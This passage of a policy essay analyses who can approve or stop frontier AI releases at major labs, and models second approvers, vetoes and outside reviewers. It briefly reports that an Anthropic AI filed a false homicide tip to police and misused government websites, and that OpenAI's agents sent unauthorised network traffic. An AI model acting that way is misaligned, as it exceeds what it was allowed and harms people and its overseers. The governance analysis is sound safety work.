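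The auditor's reports go to an independent committee, which Zuckerberg said would be each company's own board. No public authority receives them. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement, but did not say what they would be.

The value of these audits will therefore depend on the board that reads them. A critical report at Anthropic would go to a board with a majority appointed by the trust, while one at Meta would go to directors who need Zuckerberg's votes to keep their seats. Even if both companies fully complied with the accord, a CEO could ignore the auditor much more easily at Meta.

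The federal government has also put pressure on AI companies outside the accord. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had submitted a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and had improperly interacted with government websites. VandeHei and Allen report that the White House then declared that reporting security incidents and remedying any harm was "not optional" for companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had also begun investigating possible harms to consumers.

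According to Austin, Trump had threatened the companies with the government's criminal and regulatory power if they tried to slow AI development. A CEO who wants to delay a release may worry about the government as well as competitors and investors. But OpenAI had delayed Astra the month before the accord and told the administration about it, so a company could at least delay a single model on its own initiative.

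OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting, and plan to launch it by early 2027. Austin points out that the companies modelled it on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, but that it would have no federal agency supervising it, as the brokers' body does. It isn't clear whether the new authority could block a release.

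The table compares the powers within each company and leaves out courts and regulators.

| Company | Who can approve a release | Who can stop a release | Who can remove the person deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The CEO or a delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The CEO; the foundation's Safety and Security Committee; the board, which can reverse a decision | The commercial board, whose directors the foundation appoints and removes |
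| Anthropic | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer under the May 2025 policy; the 2026 prospectus does not make this clear | The same executives; the board through its general authority over management | The board, where the trust appoints four of seven directors and the founders' votes decide the other three |
| Google DeepMind | Management, with internal councils reviewing dangerous capabilities | Google's senior executives; Alphabet's board | Alphabet's management and board; Page and Brin together can elect the board |
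| Meta | Management under Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg; the board in principle | The board in principle, but Zuckerberg controls its election |
| xAI | Management under Musk | Musk; SpaceX's board in principle | SpaceX's board in principle, but Musk controls most of the votes |

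## What the evidence implies for concentrating AI decisions

Almost all the evidence on executives' traits and power comes from ordinary companies. Leaders of frontier AI companies differ from the executives studied, and some of these differences weaken the comparison more than others.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Founders or co-founders run OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Boards hired most of the CEOs in the research on traits. A new CEO rarely changes a firm's debt, perhaps partly because boards choose someone to carry out a policy the firm already wants. No board chose Mark Zuckerberg that way, and his directors need his votes. The founder effect that Adams and colleagues found is also a limited guide, because it combines power with personality and the type of company.

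We can also infer little about five people from averages of large samples. If these leaders vary as much in their taste for risk as other CEOs, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them is in the boldest tenth of CEOs.

A more serious problem is that most studies measure risk to shareholders, while the main worry about AI releases is harm to everyone else. Suppose a company worth $500 billion considers a release that will earn it $2 billion but has a one in 1,000 chance of doing $5 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $5 billion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its shareholders' expected loss is at most $0.5 billion, and on average they gain from the release.

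This danger would barely affect volatility, the usual measure of firm risk. If a share's annual volatility is 40%, adding a one in 1,000 chance of losing everything raises it to about 40.1%. A trait could therefore matter a great deal for catastrophes and have no visible relation to volatility. The studies of banks come closest to measuring the relevant harm, because bank failures hurt people who own no shares in the bank, but they cover very few crises.

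Competition may also leave leaders little room to act on their temperament. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that developers recoup much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that AI leaders increasingly thought progress might soon need to slow down, but no company could risk slowing down alone. If that is right, a cautious leader and a bold one might release similar models at about the same time. OpenAI's delay of Astra shows that leaders have some freedom, but it doesn't show that a company could hold a model back for a year.

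### Reasons to expect larger personal effects

Other features of AI companies should make the person in charge matter more. Their leaders have wide discretion, since most companies' safety frameworks leave important steps to executives' judgement and several founders control enough votes to choose their own boards.

The evidence about a new model is often ambiguous too. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Upper echelons theory predicts that executives' temperament matters more when the evidence is ambiguous. There are also few precedents. A bank's CEO can consult the default rates on thousands of earlier loans, but nobody has a comparable record for models that can break into other companies'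 systems.

These arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured how executives' personal traits affect AI releases, so we can't apply the effect sizes from earlier studies to them. For example, we can't predict how a CEO would handle a dangerous model from whether they have a pilot's licence.

The finding that results vary more when one person holds power is more likely to apply to AI decisions, because it requires only that people make different mistakes. Adams and colleagues also found that powerful CEOs did no worse on average, but their average leaves out harm to people outside the company, so this finding is not reassuring about AI.

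### Screening leaders or dividing authority

A company worried about reckless release decisions could try to screen out reckless candidates, or it could stop anyone from deciding alone. The research on traits gives little support to screening, which requires an accurate prediction about one person.

Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.15 with how much risk leaders take, and a board wants to avoid the most reckless 5% of candidates. If it rejects the 10% of candidates who score highest on the trait, it will exclude about 16% of the reckless ones, compared with 10% if it rejected the same number at random. About 92% of those it rejected would not have been reckless. Even with a correlation of 0.5, a board choosing between two candidates whose trait scores were one standard deviation apart would pick the bigger risk-taker about a third of the time if it chose the lower scorer.

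Screening also does nothing about leaders who already have the job and control the votes. If boards relied on a known test, candidates would learn to pass it, for example by asking for a smaller photograph after hearing that large ones suggest narcissism.

Boards should still use what they know about a candidate. Directors who have seen an executive hide bad news have much better evidence than a personality proxy provides. But if they can't identify the dangerous person in advance, they can limit what any one person can do. Dividing authority works, whatever people's traits, if they sometimes make mistakes and don't always make the same ones.

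### How a second approver changes the odds

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, gave the mathematics behind the earlier comparison of a CEO who decides alone with two executives who must agree. They called a system in which two people must both approve a project a "hierarchy", and one in which either can approve it alone a "polyarchy". If each person approves a given project with probability *p*, and their judgements are independent, the probabilities are:

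*hierarchy: p²*

*polyarchy: p × (2 − p)*

Suppose one executive approves 20% of bad AI releases and 90% of good ones. If two such executives must agree, they will approve only 4% of the bad releases, but only 81% of the good ones.

Whether a second approval is worthwhile depends on the releases that the two executives would disagree about. Sah and Stiglitz explain in their 1985 draft that the organisation should require both approvals if going ahead with the disputed projects would do more harm than good on average. In the example, the executives disagree about 18% of good releases and 32% of bad ones. If nine in ten proposed releases are good, the disputed ones include about five good releases for every bad one. A second approval is then worthwhile if a bad release does more than about five times as much harm as a good release does good. A small update to a chatbot probably doesn't meet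 that condition, but a model that could help someone make a pathogen almost certainly does.

Each further approver is harder to justify. A third would reduce the share of bad releases approved from 4% to 0.8%, and the share of good ones from 81% to 73%. That is worthwhile only if a bad release does at least about 23 times as much harm as a good one does good. For a fourth approver, the figure is about 100. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, also included the cost of each extra evaluation in working out how many people should decide.

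*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) was the first large test of the theory, using 609 mutual funds that made more than 150,000 share purchases between late 2004 and early 2007. A purchase counted as bad if the share then did worse than the average of those the fund might have bought, and failing to buy a share that did better counted as a missed opportunity. As the theory predicts, funds whose managers all had to agree made fewer bad purchases and missed more opportunities than funds whose managers could each buy alone. The total amount of error, counting both kinds, was about the same.

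The results give weaker support for adding a second signature than this suggests. Funds with one manager fell between the two groups, but the comparison that matters here is with funds that required agreement, and that difference wasn't significant. Structure alone explained less than 1% of the variation in either kind of error, perhaps because share prices are so hard to predict. Funds also chose their own structures, so careful managers may have preferred to work by consensus.

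### Five companies facing the same choice

Several companies can each release a dangerous model, which makes one person's mistake more likely to matter. Suppose five companies independently decide whether to release a dangerous model, and each has one approver who passes 20% of bad releases. The chance that at least one company releases its model is 67%. If each company instead requires approval from two people who judge independently, the chance is 18%.

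The public would lose little from the extra caution in this example. Even with two approvers at each company, all five would hold back a good release only about once in 4,000 cases. A company that held back a good model would lose sales, but customers could get a similar one elsewhere.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the action. This happens even if everyone cares only about the common good. In their model, each person estimates the value of an action with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. For a harmful action:

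*chance that someone acts = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

Here *N* is the number of people who could act, and *p* is the chance that any one of them wrongly thinks the action is beneficial. If the action's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 16%. The chance that someone acts is about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share their evidence, defer to a majority vote or an existing institution, or demand a higher estimate before acting. In one of their examples, the estimate should exceed 0.54 if two people could act and about 1 if four could. A CEO who followed this advice would want stronger evidence of safety because other companies might release similar models. Competition encourages CEOs to do the opposite, as OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases illustrates.

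One objection is that people who defied their peers have done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them presumably disagreed with doing so. They concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle, but suggest that successful defiance may be more memorable than harmful defiance. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes the concession. The objection is stronger for ideas and publications that others can later correct than for a release that nobody can undo.

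The model fits AI companies only roughly. It assumes that the action has the same value whoever takes it, but companies train different AI models and protect them differently. The companies' errors are also unlikely to be independent, since they may use similar tests. If all five companies always judged alike, there would be only a 20% chance that any of them approved a bad release, but in that case all five would approve it.

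Vetoes can cause the reverse problem. If any member of a group can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides, as sometimes happens in the United Nations Security Council. If five people could each veto a release, and each independently approved 90% of good ones, only 59% of good releases would go ahead.

### Deference and shared incentives

The fall from 20% to 4% depends on the second approver judging independently. The fall would be smaller if the second approver were a safety officer who simply agreed with the CEO half the time.

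| | One approver | Two independent approvers | Two approvers, second defers half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad releases approved at one company | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| Good releases approved at one company | 90% | 81% | 86% |
| Chance that at least one of five companies approves the same bad release | 67% | 18% | 47% |

Shared incentives also weaken the check. Suppose competition makes executives approve 40% of bad releases instead of 20%. Two executives under the same pressure would then approve 16%, and the chance that at least one of five companies goes ahead would be 58%. If the second approver at each company were free of that pressure and still approved only 20%, the figures would be 8% and 34%. Whether the second approver's pay and career depend on the release therefore matters a great deal.

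Even when nobody has a commercial motive, two checkers often catch fewer errors than two fully independent checks would. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 82 nurses gave simulated doses of medicine, some with planted errors. Nurses working alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs who were supposed to check separately caught 77.7%. Fully independent checks would have caught about 89%, so adding a second nurse produced about half the expected gain.

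Pairs of nurses with less than five years' experience did no better than one nurse. These nurses caught 26% more errors when working alone than when they were the first of two checkers, which suggests they relied on their partner. An earlier review of 13 studies, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, also found insufficient evidence that double checking was better.

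Companies release frontier models much less often than nurses give doses of medicine, so the people approving a release may pay closer attention. But they may also be more reluctant to contradict a famous founder than one nurse is to contradict another. Consistent with this concern, Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers* reports that fund teams with a more equal structure tended to earn higher returns than hierarchical ones, although this may be partly because better managers prefer to work as equals.

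Approvers can have sensible reasons to be less strict, too. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, people in a hierarchy apply a lower standard because they know someone else will check the project. If two approvers each became lax enough to pass 45% of bad releases, together they would pass about 20%, no better than one careful approver.

### Second signatures and board vetoes

A second signature is the simplest reform, because a company can adopt it without a new law or institution. The main difficulty is keeping the second approver independent, since the signature will provide little protection if the CEO can dismiss the person who refuses to sign. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software on which astronauts' lives depend. An AI company could similarly let its board, rather than the CEO, appoint, pay and dismiss the second approver.

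In theory, a board veto can work just as well as requiring the board's approval. Sah and Stiglitz show that letting either of two people block a project gives the same results as requiring both to approve it. But this holds only if the person with the veto hears about every project, which OpenAI's current process doesn't guarantee.

OpenAI could reduce this risk by requiring its Safety and Security Committee to approve the release of any model that could do severe harm. Having to decide would also make it harder for the committee's members to claim later that nobody had told them about a problem. The requirement would add some delay, so it makes sense only for these models.

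### An outside body that can stop a release

An outside body could be independent of both the CEO and the company's need for revenue. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed outside oversight modelled on aircraft regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Qualified third parties would test models above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release that posed unacceptable risks in these areas.

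A rule that applied to every company would ease companies' fear of losing ground to competitors if they acted alone. It could also favour large companies like Anthropic, which can afford the tests more easily than small companies can.

In the five-company example, one outside reviewer would reduce the danger more than a second signature at each company. Suppose the reviewer also passes 20% of bad releases and applies the same judgement to all five companies. Adding this reviewer to the one approver inside each company cuts the chance that at least one bad release goes ahead from 67% to 13%, while adding second signatures instead cuts it to 18%. But if the reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of good releases, nobody gets those models, so one regulator's mistakes harm the public more than one company's excessive caution.

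*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues against a single central regulator for practical and political reasons. It proposes that the government authorise and oversee several private bodies that compete to certify developers. Developers could choose to join, and those that met the standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

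Competition between certifiers could let companies look for the most lenient one. If companies could try three independent certifiers that each passed 20% of bad applicants, 49% of bad applicants would eventually get a certificate. Ball includes safeguards against this, and the proposal depends heavily on whether they work. The system is also voluntary, so it wouldn't bind a company that preferred to risk the lawsuits.

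The US government has already influenced model releases through informal requests. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a blog post citing The Verge, says OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of business customers at the Trump administration's request. Anthropic had also pulled its Fable model in response to the government. The post warns that a government could use such influence to shape how models describe the world. Amodei's proposal addresses this by limiting the power to the four dangers and calling for protection against political favouritism. A published legal test that companies could challenge in court would be safer than private requests.

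*Who Can Say No?* proposes a contract that could take effect before any law. Independent supervisors inside each company, paid from a common fund, could stop training runs above a set size, releases above a set capability level, and the use of autonomous agents outside an isolated test environment. The power to stop training and releases would begin only when enough companies had signed, so that the first to sign would not have to slow down alone.

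This is a reasonable way to start, but the contract would be weakest when it was most needed. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a company might withdraw when facing a stop that could set its work back by years. Supervisors may also fail to use their powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

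### Named responsibility

Dividing authority can make it harder to tell who is responsible. Sah and Stiglitz mention a common complaint that collective decisions in bureaucracies make it difficult to reward or punish individuals. *Who Can Say No?* therefore proposes that a company name one person who owns each important decision. Before acting, the company would record the evidence, any objections, and whether it could still reverse the decision. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary.

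Requiring approvers to record their reasons wouldn't stop a bad release by itself, but it could make the other checks work better. A second approver who has to give written reasons will find it harder to rely on the CEO's judgement. The records would also show how often objections changed a decision, which would be better evidence that the check works than a description of the process.

Naming people could also make them too cautious. A surgeon can lower their patients' death rate by refusing to operate on the sickest, and an executive who fears blame could refuse every difficult release. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that reviewers judge whether people handled the evidence and objections properly, rather than whether the decision turned out well.

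They also want companies to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Comparing the two times could show that checks are falling behind, though a long review can still be poor.

The evidence for these proposals is mostly analogy. The paper lists 50 older practices, from football referees to car recalls, but says these don't show that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

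### The case for leaving one person in charge

The need for speed in an emergency is a good reason to give one person authority, but mainly the authority to stop a system. If a model is breaking into another company's computers, an engineer should be able to pause it without waiting for a committee to meet. A company can give many people the power to pause a model and still require two approvals to release or restart it.

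Delaying a release can also do harm. A model that finds security flaws may help companies fix them before criminals use them. A deadline for the second approver could limit such delays, as long as a missed deadline didn't count as approval.

Having one decision-maker also makes accountability clear. Requiring a second person's approval would preserve most of this advantage, because a named owner would still answer for the decision to go ahead.

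The best argument for concentration is that a secure leader can refuse a release that investors and employees want. Directors who own shares may be more eager for revenue than the CEO, and a founder who controls the votes can disappoint them without being fired. A board that could force a release over the CEO's objection might therefore make the company more dangerous. Requiring two approvals avoids this problem because the CEO can still block a release.

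The same security would also let a reckless founder ignore warnings, and even a careful leader will eventually be replaced. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz found that the quality of managers varies more over time when authority to appoint them is more centralised. A founder who wants the company to remain cautious therefore has good reason to accept a second approver before choosing a successor.
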